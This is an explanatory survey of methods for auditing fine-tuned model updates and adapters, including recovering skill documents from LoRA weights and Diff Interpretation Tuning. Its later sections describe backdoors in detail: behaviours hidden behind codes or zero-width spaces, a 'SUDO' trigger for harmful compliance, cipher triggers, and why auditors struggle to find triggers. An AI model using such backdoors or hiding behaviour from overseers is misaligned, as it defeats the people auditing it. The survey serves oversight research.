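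The same results are relevant to FlexOlmo. Its collections were chosen to be very different, and a router can easily separate code from news. If two hospitals each contributed an expert trained on similar patient notes, their router rows would probably be alike, and the router's choice between them would be weak evidence of which hospital's data had shaped an answer.

### Designing experts to be readable

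Some researchers try to train experts to specialise. For each training document, *EMO* (2026) averages the router's probabilities over all the tokens, keeps the experts with the highest averages, and lets each token choose only among those. An overseer could then log one short list of experts per document. A shorter list forces more specialisation but leaves the model less flexible.

*Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (2025) focuses on the internal structure of the experts, on the premise that wide layers with few active units are easier to interpret. Herbst and colleagues found some support for this. In the models they compared, a neuron inside an expert was more likely to match a single concept than a neuron in an ordinary MLP, and the advantage was larger in models that ran a smaller fraction of their experts. They tested each expert only on tokens that the router had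 sent to it, so the router's sorting of the text may explain some of the advantage.

Herbst and colleagues still warn against relying on labels, which can hide how an expert depends on the prompt or on other experts. They recommend treating a label as a tentative summary and checking it by switching the expert off.

### Finding a fact and changing it

Even a correct label or core set may not show where to make a correction. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase et al., 2023) tested this in ordinary dense models. The paper used causal tracing, which adds noise to the name in a prompt so that the model loses the answer, then restores the original activations one layer at a time to see where the answer comes back. If the fact is stored in the layer where the answer comes back, editing that layer's weights should be the best way to change the fact.

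Tracing results mostly did not predict how well edits worked. The choice of layer alone explained part of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results explained at most another 3.2% of it. The link between tracing results and edit success was strongest when the edit used the same noisy input as the tracing, but it was still weak. Editing five layers instead of one, to match the number that the tracing restored, made little difference.

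Later results are mixed. Nadaf tried and failed to edit the misaligned directions out of a trained model's weights, which is consistent with Hase's result. Zhou and colleagues switched off the neurons found for an area and report that models rely on them, though this tests removal, not correction. Zhuo and colleagues propose that editing an expert would mainly affect the features it drives, but they did not test this.

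Memory slots are the clearest case where location helps. When Lin and colleagues trained only 50 slots, choosing them by TF-IDF gave better learning and less forgetting than choosing the most-read slots. The architecture explains why this differs from Hase's result. Changing a slot's value can affect an answer only if the model reads that slot. In a dense model, many layers can change the same answer, and the layer that normally supplies it is not necessarily the best one to edit.

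This also limits what removing an update can do. Restoring the old values undoes what the update wrote, but it doesn't remove a false belief already encoded in the base model's other layers.

### Ten modules and 1,024 combinations

An on/off test of a single update takes two runs. With ten separable modules, each either on or off, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible models, and every further module doubles the number. Starting with all ten on and switching off one at a time takes only 11 runs, but it can miss a module's effect completely.

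Suppose a unit in a later layer produces some unwanted behaviour when its input exceeds 10. The base model contributes 9, and modules A and B each add 2, for a total of 13. Switching off either module alone leaves 11, so the behaviour persists and neither module seems responsible. The behaviour stops only when both are switched off, which lowers the input to 9.

Starting from the base model and adding one module at a time fails in a different case. If the base model gives the unit 7, either module alone raises it to 9 and nothing happens, while both together raise it to 11 and trigger the behaviour. A standard measure of interaction is

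I = f(A and B) − f(A) − f(B) + f(neither)

For the unit's input this is 11 − 9 − 9 + 7 = 0, so the two effects add up exactly. For the behaviour, with 1 for present and 0 for absent, it is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. The modules' effects can therefore add up exactly inside the model while the modules still interact in their effect on its behaviour. OpenAI suspects an effect of this kind in its sycophantic GPT-4o update.

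Testing the full set of ten modules, then the set with each module and each pair removed in turn, takes 1 + 10 + 45 = 56 runs. That is manageable, but it would miss a behaviour that persists until three modules are removed.

FlexOlmo's scores show such effects, at least on ability. The table compares the public model, the best model trained on a single private collection, and the full combination. All scores are on a scale of 0 to 100.

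| Test | Public model | Best single collection | All combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 1.1 | 21.0 (code) | 17.2 |
| Writing poems | 47.8 | 67.5 (creative writing) | 62.2 |
| Writing news | 76.0 | 77.7 (news) | 80.7 |
| Harder knowledge questions (MMLU-Pro) | 26.2 | 27.0 (educational text) | 30.9 |
| Nine multiple-choice sets | 68.7 | 64.7 (Reddit) | 70.8 |

On the multiple-choice sets, each collection alone made the model worse, but combining them made it better, the opposite of what testing them one by one would suggest. On programming and poetry, the combination improved the model less than the best single collection did. The single-collection scores seem to come from separately trained dense models, so part of the gap could reflect the training method rather than interaction between experts. Seven removable experts allow 128 combinations, and the researchers publish scores for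 only a few.

In a model with a router, switching off a module also changes how the model uses the others. FlexOlmo runs four experts on each token, so when an operator withdraws one of them, the fifth-ranked expert takes its place and the weights of the others change. The difference between the outputs with and without the expert therefore includes the effect of the replacement. To isolate what the expert itself added to an answer, an operator can keep the original selection and set that expert's output to zero. Full withdrawal shows what users would get without the expert.

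A contribution log reduces the number of module combinations to try for any one answer. If only three of ten modules contributed noticeably, there are 8 on/off combinations to try instead of 1,024. This reduction applies only to that answer, because a different prompt can bring in other modules. Switching one module off can also change which of the others the router selects.

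## Recovering a written skill from an adapter

Nobody can check whether a description of FlexOlmo's news expert is correct, because no document states what the expert learned. Some adapters do have such a document, in the form of an agent skill. A skill is a text, usually a few hundred to a few thousand words long, that tells a language model how to do one kind of task, such as reviewing code. An agent (a model that acts in steps and sees the result of each) normally has the skill in its prompt at every step, which uses a lot of tokens.

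*LatentSkill* (2026) describes a way to turn a written skill into an adapter. A hypernetwork (a network that outputs another network's weights) reads the skill once and produces a rank-8 adapter for Qwen3-8B. On one test set from ALFWorld, a text-based game of household chores, agents with these adapters completed 74.3% of the tasks. Agents with the same skills in their prompts completed 52.9%, and their prompts were almost three times as long.

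A reviewer can read a written skill before trusting it, but the adapter made from it is 21.8 million numbers. Swadha, Shekar and colleagues (2026) tried to reverse this conversion in *From LoRA to Language*. Their readers, programs built around a language model, are given an adapter and its frozen base model and have to write the skill back out. The researchers had the original skill, so they could score the result against it.

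### Recitation, behaviour and coverage

How much of a written skill a reader can recover from an adapter depends on how the adapter learned it. A recitation adapter learns to print the skill document after a trigger phrase, so it stores the text. For a behavioural adapter, the base model answers requests with the skill in its prompt, and the trainer fits the adapter to give the same answers without the skill in the prompt, so the adapter never has to produce the text. Swadha and colleagues consider behavioural adapters the common case in practice.

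The hypernetwork's adapters are closer to recitation because its developers first trained it on about 171,000 skill documents. The adapted model had to reproduce each document or complete a shortened copy. The developers then tuned the hypernetwork on recordings of agents doing tasks.

To score a recovered document, the researchers first list the original's key instructions. A judge model then marks each one as full, partial, missing or contradicted in the recovered text:

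coverage = (number full + ½ × number partial) / total number of instructions

If the recovered text covers three of ten instructions fully and two partially, coverage is 40%. The main judge gives probabilities instead of a single verdict, so an instruction it rates 60% likely to be full and 30% likely to be partial counts as 0.75. Coverage ignores anything the reader made up, so the researchers also report how much of the recovered text the original doesn't support.

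The reader can score points by guessing what such a skill would normally contain. The wrong-adapter control measures this guessing by giving the reader an adapter for another skill and scoring its output against the original document. If the score barely changes from the score with the right adapter, the reader wasn't using the adapter.

### Naming an adapter from its weights

Adapters for different skills are mostly alike. Their average cosine similarity is 0.88, where 1 means two adapters point in the same direction. Subtracting the average adapter leaves 11.6% of the total squared size, and this remainder distinguishes one skill from another. For example, the adapters (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98. Their average is (10, 0), and subtracting it leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which point in opposite directions.

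The researchers multiplied the main output directions of this remainder by the matrix the model uses to score possible next tokens. The same step brought up "cautious" for the safe-choice adapter. Of the top 40 words for each adapter, 73% occurred in its own skill document and 11% in the other test documents. The researchers also trained a small network to match adapters to documents. It picked the right document from 237 candidates for all 37 test skills.

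The perfect score is for picking the right document out of 237, which takes about 7.9 bits of information (log₂ 237). Writing out a 1,000-token skill takes about 2,500 bits beyond what the base model could already guess, by the researchers' estimate of 2.5 bits per token. Picking also works only if someone already has the right document to put on the list.

An operator who downloads an adapter with its supposed skill document can use the keyword score to quickly check whether the two match. On 537 unseen adapters, the score had an AUC of 0.905, meaning that a true match would outscore a false one about 90% of the time. But the score covers the skill as a whole, so a publisher who altered one instruction before training would probably still pass.

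### Removing the ambiguity of A and B

Different pairs of A and B can give the same update, as in the earlier example, where the component values were 3 and 5 in one version and 8 and 5 in the other. A network trained on the raw matrices may therefore learn details that depend on which pair was chosen, not on the update itself.

Han, Neri and colleagues (2026), in *W2T*, convert every adapter to one standard form first. They could do this by applying singular value decomposition to the full product, but that matrix may have millions of entries. Instead they use QR decomposition, which splits a matrix into a part Q with perpendicular columns of length 1 and a small part R:

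B = Q_B R_B

Aᵀ = Q_A R_A

M = R_B R_Aᵀ

At rank 8, M has 64 entries however large the original matrix is. Its singular value decomposition gives the strengths of the update's components, and multiplying its singular vectors by Q_B and Q_A gives the components' full-sized directions. In the reported test, this was 93 times faster than decomposing the whole matrix.

Suppose the columns in the earlier example are b₁ = (3, 0) and b₂ = (0, 2). The version with the rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) gives a matrix with 3 and 2 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The version with the rows (1, 1) and (0, 1) uses the columns (3, 0) and (−3, 2) and gives the same matrix. Both therefore have one component of strength 3 that reads the first coordinate and one of strength 2 that reads the second. The sign of each direction remains arbitrary, so W2T fixes it by convention. If both strengths were 3, the two components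 could still be mixed without changing the matrix. The standard form also may not be meaningful, because its directions are always perpendicular and the concepts an adapter learned may not be.

Han and colleagues then trained a network on the standardised components to predict facts about each adapter's training data. An AUC of 50% is no better than guessing.

| Adapters | Number of adapters | Attributes to predict | AUC |
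|---|---|---|---|
| Image adapters, one per celebrity | 10,177 | 40 facial attributes | 89.6% |
| Image adapters, one per bird photograph | 11,788 | 312 bird traits | 73.7% |
| Language adapters, one per short text | 20,000 | 28 emotions | 61.3% |

Ordinary networks that read the raw A and B matrices scored between 48% and 61% on the same collections, so the standard form matters a great deal. The result is weak for language adapters, which are the most like a written skill. However, each of them was trained on a single text, so there may be little to recover.

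The network gives an overseer a little information about an adapter's origin when the records are missing. But it can predict only attributes its developers chose in advance, and training it takes thousands of labelled adapters. It is also worse at predicting rare attributes, which an overseer needs when looking for something unusual. On the celebrity adapters, its F1 score is 75% when common attributes count for more and 50% when all 40 count equally.

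W2T can also predict one effect of an adapter, its accuracy on a particular test. Han's group trained 10,000 adapters on the same school science questions with different settings, and W2T predicted their test accuracy with an average error of 0.32 percentage points. This is useful for sorting a large collection, but it covers only one test, which the developers had already run on thousands of similar adapters.

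The same restriction applies to harmful training. In *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, Paul (2026) distinguished adapters with different training objectives without error when they all came from one training method. Across 24 adapters, a measure computed from the weights had a rank correlation of 0.72 with how often the model complied with harmful requests. Other training methods need their own calibration, and an overseer may not know which method a publisher used.

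Some methods for reading adapters accept open questions. *LoRAcles* are language models that take an adapter's weights as input and answer questions about it. Goel and colleagues train an adapter that makes a fine-tuned model describe how fine-tuning changed it. Both give short answers, so neither replaces the skill document.

### Measuring how much of the text gets through

Swadha and colleagues first tried to recover the written skill from the adapter's weights with a learned map. A network encoded the whole adapter into a short sequence of vectors, which they gave to a language model as a kind of prompt. They trained the network and the language model together to produce the skill.

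To measure how much a reader takes from an adapter, they define the adapter gap:

G = (1/n) × average of [ log q(s | Δ) − log q(s | Δ′) ]

Here s is the true document, n is its length in tokens, and q(s | Δ) is the probability the reader assigns to the whole document when given the right adapter, Δ. Δ′ is the adapter for another skill. If the reader assigns every token a probability of 0.5 with the right adapter and 0.25 with the wrong one, the gap is log(0.5/0.25) ≈ 0.69 per token. Dividing by log 2 converts this to one bit per token, or 1,000 bits for a document of 1,000 tokens.

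The learned map had a gap of 0.001, or about one bit for the whole document. The highest gap among the five designs tried was 0.006, or almost nine bits, which is fewer than the 13.4 bits needed to identify one of the 11,000 training skills. With only eight training skills, the same design learned to use the adapter completely, so the channel can carry information. With thousands of skills, it hardly used the adapter even for the documents it had trained on, so overfitting doesn't explain the failure.

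The task is probably hard because an update's effect depends on the base model, as in the two-by-two example. A network given only the adapter would have to learn from a few thousand examples how each possible change affects the base model's behavior. Running the adapter inside the base model avoids this problem.

The Executing Writer attaches the skill adapter to its frozen base model and adds a second adapter, of rank 16, trained to make the adapted model write out its own skill document. The second adapter learned from 11,000 pairs of skills and adapters, and at test time it works with skills it has never seen. One version receives only a plain request for the document, and another also receives the keywords and a set of similar instruction lines from other skills.

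| Reader | Coverage | Coverage with the wrong adapter | Bits per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the closest training document | 26.9% | not applicable | not applicable |
| Writer with keywords | 16.1% | 3.3% | 120 |
| Writer with keywords and similar lines | 22.3% | 1.6% | 180 |
| Learned map from the weights | 20.9% | 23.1% | 1 |
| Executing Writer, adapter only | 38.7% | 1.5% | 5,210 |
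| Executing Writer, adapter plus text | 43.7% | 1.3% | 5,260 |

The learned map has respectable coverage, but the control, which supplies the wrong adapter, shows that the map ignored the adapter. It evidently relied on the keywords and similar lines it also received. The Executing Writers' coverage falls to almost zero with the wrong adapter. This happened even to the Writer given extra text that still described the right skill, so that Writer followed the adapter over the text.

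The 5,000-bit difference is exaggerated because a wrong adapter pushes the writer towards another document, which makes the true one look especially unlikely. Compared with having no adapter, the right one adds about 2,000 bits, which is still over ten times as much as any reader got from the weights alone.

The absolute coverage figures are uncertain too. A second judge gave the Executing Writers about 60%, and the two judges agreed on only 272 of 485 verdicts. No human checked the scores, although the second judge was too generous in about ten of 12 sampled disagreements. Both judges still ranked the Executing Writers first.

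The invented material is at least as troublesome for an overseer as the gaps, because an overseer without the original can't tell the real rules from the invented ones. The original did not support 39% of what the Executing Writers wrote. One recovered skill, for routing animation requests, was almost twice as long as the original and included a tier of rules that the skill's author never wrote.

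### Adapters that store their text

The same writers did much better on recitation adapters, without any further training. For 41 skills from SkillsBench, a public benchmark, they recovered 80% to 84% of the written instructions at rank 16 and 90% to 93% at rank 64. The rank-16 adapters had already memorised their documents perfectly, so the extra rank made the text easier to recover rather than making room to store it. A smaller update is easier to study one component at a time, but it can be harder to recover text from.

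The researchers also tested whether the recovered documents work. They wrote 323 tasks that depend on details of the skills and gave them to the base model, which scored 55.5% with no skill and 77.0% with the original skill in its prompt. With documents recovered from the rank-64 adapters, it scored 73.8% and 75.1%, which is 85% and 91% of the gain from the original skill.

*LatentSkill* presents adapters as a less exposed way to store a skill because the prompt contains no skill text for an attacker to extract. It tested an extraction attack on the prompt but reported how many tasks the agent still completed, not how much of the skill leaked. Someone who has the adapter file and the base model doesn't need to attack the prompt. Swadha and colleagues warn that a company shouldn't expect a skill to stay private just because it released only the weights.

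### Adapters that learned only the behaviour

The researchers then trained behavioural adapters for the same 41 skills. For each skill, the base model wrote about 240 requests and answered them with the skill in its prompt. The adapter learned to give those answers from the requests alone. The Executing Writers recovered 1% to 2% of the written instructions from these adapters. They scored 8.3% with the wrong adapter, which reflects chance overlap between documents, so the right adapter did worse than chance.

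The adapters had still learned a good part of the skill. With a rank-16 adapter attached and no document in the prompt, the base model scored 68.0% on the 323 tasks:

(68.0 − 55.5) / (77.0 − 55.5) = 58%

At rank 64 the figure was 47%. The documents the writers produced from the rank-64 adapters restored between −4% and 1% of the gain. An overseer could tell from an on/off test that such an adapter changes the model's answers, but the written description would be useless.

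The writers failed partly because they had trained only on adapters that store their text. The researchers therefore trained a writer on 45 behavioural adapters, using a smaller model. It recovered 7.3% of the instructions for unseen skills, compared with 1.2% for a wrong adapter, but with only eight test skills this difference could be due to chance. The writer had also memorised its training documents. Training on several hundred adapters might work better, but nobody has tried it.

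### An agent that compares the two models

The last reader needs no training. An agent based on one of Anthropic's Claude models runs the base model on the same tasks with the adapter off and on, looks for differences in behavior, and writes a skill of up to about 800 words from what it sees.

The researchers tested the method on ALFWorld with a behavioural adapter for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, trained on 1,477 expert games. The adapter raised the win rate on 134 unseen games from 25.4% to 81.3%. The agent could play practice games with either the base or the adapted model, ask both for their next move, and try out drafts on the base model. It never learned whether a draft won games. Its only feedback was a score for how often the base model, given the draft, chose the same move as the adapted model.

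The researchers then gave each finished skill to the base model and calculated the share of the adapter's gain it recovered, the same measure Ward and colleagues used for the reasoning adapter.

| What the agent had | Games won | Share of the adapter's gain |
|---|---|---|
| The right adapter | 58.1% | 58% |
| Ten expert games instead of an adapter | 58.8% | 60% |
| An adapter for another task | 52.1% | 48% |
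| Only the task text | 11.3% | −25% |

The written skill recovered 58% of the gain, but the control with an adapter for another task did almost as well. The six-point difference has a confidence interval from −6 to +18, so the 58% is not good evidence that the agent successfully read the adapter. The agent evidently learned most of what it wrote by watching games and working out how to play them well.

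The average rose to 65.3% with the adapter and 67.3% without any adapter when the researchers used a stronger Claude model, five rounds of revision, and feedback on games won. They had committed in advance to a goal of a five-point advantage for the adapter. Their explanation is that the adapter had learned to imitate an expert at household chores, and a capable language model can infer most of that from the game.

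The paper's abstract reports that one of these skills raised another model, Llama-3.1-8B, from winning 5% of games to winning 55%. This is good evidence that a written skill can move between models, but weak evidence about reading adapters, because skills written without the adapter also helped the other models. Much of Llama's trouble also came from using commands the game didn't accept, which any skill would help to fix.

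### When the adapter is the source

The adapter mattered when what it had learned could not be guessed. An older adapter from a separate project converts a command for Docker, a tool for running software in isolated containers, into a configuration file. The expected file follows arbitrary conventions, such as a fixed project name. Skills recovered from this adapter produced exactly the expected file for 21.2% of 200 test commands. Skills recovered from a wrong adapter never did, and neither did a skill written from the task description alone.

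In a longer test with a stronger agent, the skills reached 26.3% after only two to four trials of the adapter, compared with 59.5% for the adapter. The skills almost matched the adapter on commands with logging options (38% against 40%) but fell far short on health checks (8% against 70%). An overseer who read such a skill would get a good account of only some of the adapter's conventions.

To create a case in ALFWorld that could not be guessed, the researchers trained two more adapters on the expert games with one pointless step added. One adapter learned to type "inventory" just before the winning move, and the other to type "look" right after first picking something up. They did so in 87% and 85% of test games, respectively, while the base model never did.

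The agent stated the right rule in 10 of 12 sessions and never stated the wrong one. Two agents without the adapter read ten demonstrations of the "inventory" rule, and both missed it. So the agent learned the rule from the adapter, which is the most encouraging result in the paper for an overseer.

The same test went badly by the paper's own measure, which counted a skill only if the base model used it to win while following the rule. This happened in 0.5% of games for "inventory" and 5.3% for "look". But even when the researchers wrote the rule into a skill themselves, the model managed this in only 3% and 19% of games. The model's trouble following the instruction hid the agent's success in finding it. That trouble matters to someone who wants a portable skill, but an auditor mainly needs the sentence that states the rule.

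Both rules came up in almost every game, so an agent that compared the models on a few games was likely to notice them. It would probably miss a rule that applies only when triggered, like the basketball model's code.

The researchers also looked for the rules inside the model. They converted the main directions of each weight update into words, but "inventory" and "look" ranked first for the ordinary ALFWorld adapter too, as did most of the game's commands. The difference in activations between the adapted and base models was more specific. After they subtracted the average over the three ALFWorld adapters, "inventory" ranked first at layer 26 for the adapter with that rule, and 447th and 5,113th for the other two. But they picked the layer after seeing the results, and the method requires closely related adapters, which an overseer with a single downloaded file won't have.

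## A model trained to describe its own update

The agent that compared two models playing ALFWorld found the "inventory" rule because it came up in almost every game. Goel and colleagues wanted to find behaviours that almost never appear, so they trained a model to describe its own update. They call this method Diff Interpretation Tuning (DIT).

The task is question answering. Given a model, a fine-tuned version of it and a question about how the two differ, a method must answer correctly in words. One reason for this choice is that researchers can make test cases with known answers. Working out what an unknown update does is hard, but it is easy to train an update to do one particular thing and record what that is.

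### Making updates with known answers

Goel and colleagues began with a list of topics, including the NBA, Lady Gaga, quantum mechanics and homemade lava lamps. For each topic, GPT-4o mini answered 270 questions as a "big fan" who worked the topic into every answer. The researchers then trained a rank-1 adapter to answer the same way, but only when the user's message started with the right SEP code.

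To hide the behaviour, they trained on each question with the right code, with a wrong code and with no code. With the right code, the adapter learned the fan's answer. In the other two versions, the training penalised any departure from the base model's next-token probabilities, and the version with no code counted five times as much as either of the others. For Qwen3-4B, one such update took about 29 seconds on one graphics processor and cost 1.6 cents, so the 4,660 updates they trained on cost about $75, not counting the text generation.

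The next step was to train one more adapter, of rank 16, which the researchers add on top of each update in turn. This DIT adapter, A, learns by minimising

L(A) = −(1/n) Σᵢ Σₜ log P(yᵢ,ₜ | qᵢ, yᵢ,₁ … yᵢ,ₜ₋₁)

Here qᵢ is the question about update i, yᵢ,ₜ is token t of the correct answer, and n is the number of updates. P is the probability the model assigns to that token when update i and A are both switched on. If the answer is "Harry Potter" and the model assigns its two words probabilities of 0.2 and 0.9, the loss is 1.61 + 0.11, or about 1.7. The loss approaches zero as both probabilities approach 1.

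The question is always the same ("What topic were you trained on?"), so the correct answer depends only on the update. DIT runs the updated model, whereas *LoRAcles* read an adapter's weights.

### Hidden topics behind a code

Of the 4,760 updates, the researchers kept 100 for testing, each with a topic that the DIT adapter had not seen, such as the NBA. Another language model, o4-mini, scored each answer from 1 to 5 by how close it was to the true topic. The answer "Artistic Expression" scored 4 when the true topic was art exhibitions, and "The Great Wall of China" scored 1 when it was the Vietnamese War.

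For comparison, the researchers asked the updated models, without DIT, either the same direct question or twenty ordinary ones, and had o4-mini guess the topic from the replies. They did this with and without the code. The table shows average scores.

| Base model | One question | Twenty questions | One question with the code | Twenty questions with the code | DIT, no code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
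| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.17 | 2.12 | 2.79 | 4.66 | 4.29 |
| Qwen3-4B | 1.21 | 1.38 | 3.28 | 4.73 | 4.76 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.08 | 1.82 | 3.12 | 4.72 | 4.71 |
| Gemma3-1B | 1.17 | 1.46 | 3.40 | 4.62 | 4.14 |
| Gemma3-4B | 1.12 | 1.55 | 4.09 | 4.62 | 4.82 |

On the three larger models, DIT without the code did about as well as someone who had the code and asked twenty questions. It was weaker on the two smallest models, and 16 of the 100 answers on Gemma3-1B scored 1. Scoring the answers by embedding similarity instead of with o4-mini gave the same overall pattern.

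The researchers also tested an agent based on GPT-5.1, which could send up to 20 messages to both the base model and the updated one. It did worse than the twenty fixed questions, although those went only to the updated model. Raising the limit to 100 messages on Qwen3-4B barely helped, but the same agent did well once it had the code. Goel and colleagues suspect that the twenty questions were close enough to the training questions to occasionally set off the behaviour by accident, while the agent's own questions were not. Comparing two models' responses is therefore a poor way to find a behaviour trained to stay hidden.

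DIT needs many example updates to train on. On Qwen3-4B, the average score was 1.19 after training on four updates, 3.24 after 72 and 4.17 after 291, and it levelled off at around 1,200 updates. All of these updates came from the same recipe as the test updates, which makes the test easier than a real audit.

The kind of trigger used in training turned out not to matter much. The researchers hid new topics behind a zero-width space, a character that takes up no room on the screen, and tested a DIT adapter that had seen only SEP codes. On Qwen3-4B, the adapter scored 4.66 when the character came at the start of the message and 4.58 when it came at a random position.

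### Recovering a news headline

In a second test, the DIT adapter had to produce a whole sentence rather than a topic of one word or phrase, and that sentence appeared nowhere in the training data. GPT-4o mini wrote 100 news stories for each of 8,860 invented headlines, spreading each headline's content over several sentences so that no single sentence resembled it. The researchers trained a rank-8 update on each set of stories, always with the prompt "Please generate a short news story." They trained a new DIT adapter on 8,760 of the updates and tested it on the other 100.

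| Base model | Direct question | Twenty questions | Summary of a story the model wrote | DIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 1.00 | 1.98 | 3.65 | 4.22 |
| Gemma3-4B | 1.00 | 2.25 | 4.11 | 4.56 |

The gap is smaller here because nothing was hidden. Anyone who gave the updated model its training prompt got a story about the event, which o4-mini could summarise. An overseer who didn't know the prompt would not have that advantage.

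DIT's mistakes read as smoothly as its correct answers. When the true headline was about a coalition that got armed officers removed from school campuses, DIT reported a successful campaign against school uniforms. For a headline about a dragon boat race in Vancouver, it added a crowd of over 10,000 that the headline didn't mention, and the judge still gave the answer a 5. A high score therefore means that the subject is right, but an overseer would have to check the details separately.

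### Higher ranks and dense updates

Goel and colleagues then tested whether DIT depends on updates being small and separable. For two of the five models, they applied DIT adapters trained only on rank-1 updates to hidden-topic updates of higher rank and to dense ones that changed all the weights.

| Update under test | Qwen3-4B, DIT | Qwen3-4B, twenty questions with the code | Gemma3-4B, DIT | Gemma3-4B, twenty questions with the code |
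|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank 1 | 4.76 | 4.73 | 4.82 | 4.62 |
| Rank 8 | 4.67 | 4.71 | 4.88 | 4.60 |
| Rank 64 | 4.79 | 4.66 | 4.88 | 4.72 |
| Dense | 2.75 | 4.53 | 4.58 | 4.68 |

Rank made almost no difference. On dense updates, the Gemma adapter lost only about a quarter of a point, so separable form is not necessary. The Qwen adapter failed much more often, with 43 answers scoring 1 and 31 scoring 5.

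Dense form may not be the only reason for the Qwen result. The researchers trained the dense updates at a learning rate 100 times lower, and the hidden behaviour seems to have been weaker. With the code and a single question, the dense Qwen models scored 1.88, compared with 3.28 for the rank-1 updates. The twenty questions still brought the topic out, so the models had learned it, but DIT may have had a weaker behaviour to describe. A larger DIT adapter didn't solve the problem, since scores on dense updates stopped improving at rank 16. These dense updates also taught a single behaviour from 270 examples, far less than a developer's ordinary update would contain.

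DIT works the same way whether the update is stored separately or merged into the base model. The overseer adds the DIT adapter to the updated model and asks the question. The overseer still needs to know which base model was updated, because each DIT adapter works only with the base it was trained on.

### Other kinds of update

The DIT adapters failed on the kind of update they weren't trained to describe. On Qwen3-4B, the adapter trained to name topics scored 1.25 on news updates, and the one trained to produce headlines scored 1.22 on hidden topics. On Gemma3-4B, the scores were 1.08 and 1.16. Asking the updated model directly gives similar scores, so an overseer would have to know roughly what kind of change to expect before choosing an adapter.

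Goel and colleagues blame small and uniform training sets. Later work partly supports this. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained similar adapters on up to seven categories of planted behaviour, such as backdoors and harmful roleplay. On Qwen3-14B, the share of correct reports on new behaviours from those categories rose from 20.5% with one category to 64.4% with seven. But false reports were common. When the model had none of the behaviours the adapter had learned to report, it tended to describe one from the training set.

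All these tests used deliberately planted behaviours. Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, instead collected 213 adapters from Hugging Face, whose tasks were not necessarily related to safety auditing. They ran 1,523 safety test prompts on the models with and without each adapter and scored how far the answers complied with harmful requests. They then trained adapters to report whether the model had become safer, riskier or neither in areas such as fraud and cyberattacks.

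Their results also bear on separate storage. In a DIT adapter, the update's contribution is already mixed with the base model's. In the two-by-two example, the base output (3, 5) plus the update (0, 6) gives (3, 11), but so would a base output of (3, 8) plus an update of (0, 3). Yoshida and colleagues built an adapter that takes the two parts as separate inputs. The table shows how often each method got the direction of the change right for adapters and safety areas it had not trained on.

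| Base model | Always giving the most common answer | Ordinary adapter | Adapter with separate inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 48.4% | 47.0% | 56.3% |
| Gemma3-12B | 51.0% | 43.6% | 51.9% |

In both models, feeding in the two parts separately worked better than feeding in their sum. On Qwen, using the sum lowered the F1 score, averaged over five finer labels, from 32.5% to 17.5%. A stored adapter already keeps the two parts separate, while a dense update would first need subtraction. The accuracy is still too low to rely on. On Gemma, the better adapter barely beat a program that always gives the same answer.

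### How the adapter might work

Oddly, a model that normally mentions a topic only after a certain code can name that topic when the code isn't in the prompt. The DIT adapter may make this possible by imitating the trigger. For example, a unit in a later layer might produce basketball references when its input exceeds 10, with the base model supplying 5 and the right code, 432, adding 6. If the DIT adapter adds the 6 itself, the unit produces those references without any use of the digits 432. The adapter then only has to make the model name the subject instead of chatting about it.

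Such a shortcut may exist only because all the training triggers had the same form. If any word could be a trigger, there might be no single way to set them all off. The zero-width-space test partly addresses this concern, since the adapter had not been trained on that trigger, but the hidden behaviour was always a habit of bringing up a favourite topic. The researchers explain the adapter in a similar way and accept that more varied triggers would probably need more varied training data. They regard coverage of rare triggers and behaviours as an open question.

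If the adapter mainly brings out information already present in the updated model, something much simpler should also work. Shenoy and colleagues found that adding a single fixed vector at one layer of Qwen3-14B raised the rate of correct reports to 2.38 times the rate without it. A fixed vector can't store the answers for hundreds of different updates, so most of the information must come from the updates themselves.

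### Finding a behaviour without its trigger

DIT found behaviours but not the conditions for them. Goel and colleagues trained a DIT adapter on the same updates to report the three-digit code instead of the topic. It got 0 of 100 right on each of the five models. A random guess is right once in a thousand, so guessing would average about 0.5 correct answers in 500.

They offer an analogy with a short computer program. The program puts its input through a hash function, which turns any text into a scrambled string of fixed length, and answers "yes" if the result matches a stored string and "no" otherwise. Anyone who reads the program can see that it can answer "yes", but finding an input that makes it do so is practically impossible, because nobody knows how to run the hash function backwards. Similarly, a model may only need to set off a hidden behaviour to report it, but would have to invert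 its own trigger detector to report the trigger code.

The researchers call this partly speculation and acknowledge that finding triggers may not really be harder. Their experiments don't show that the detector resembles a hash function. A three-digit code has only 1,000 possibilities, so an overseer who knew the topic and the form of the code could try them all. However, the overseer doesn't know the form. In a related attempt, the researchers trained a list of input vectors that made the base model behave almost like the updated one, but the vectors resembled neither the real change nor the trigger.

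Some backdoors are provably hard to detect. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) showed under standard cryptographic assumptions that a trainer can give certain simple models a backdoor that no efficient test can detect, even with the weights and training data. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extended this kind of result to a large class of deeper networks.

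An overseer who used DIT on the basketball model would learn that it had something to do with the NBA. That might be enough to reject the update, but the report wouldn't show which users would see the behaviour or give any text to block or search for in old conversations. The overseer also couldn't confirm the report with an on/off test, which shows nothing without the code. A false report would look exactly like a true one, which makes the false reports in Shenoy and colleagues' tests a serious problem. Their adapters also left out a condition when tested on nine models trained to obey harmful requests written in a cipher. For seven of these models, the adapter revealed at least once that the model had stopped refusing harmful requests, but it didn't mention the cipher.

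An overseer who knows the behaviour can search for the trigger, because they can recognise a correct guess. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Poisoned to Aware*, built a training method on this. They planted backdoors in models, such as one that complies with harmful requests after the word "SUDO", and asked each model to name its trigger. Ordinary backdoored models never got any part of it right. Shen and colleagues suggest that a model which learns that a trigger leads to bad behaviour doesn't automatically learn the reverse. That would explain the failure even if the trigger is easier to recover than the input of a hash function. Training on reversed copies of the data, with the answer first and the prompt second, barely helped. Even the best of 200 guesses scored only 0.02 and 0.04 in two models, where 1 is a perfect match.

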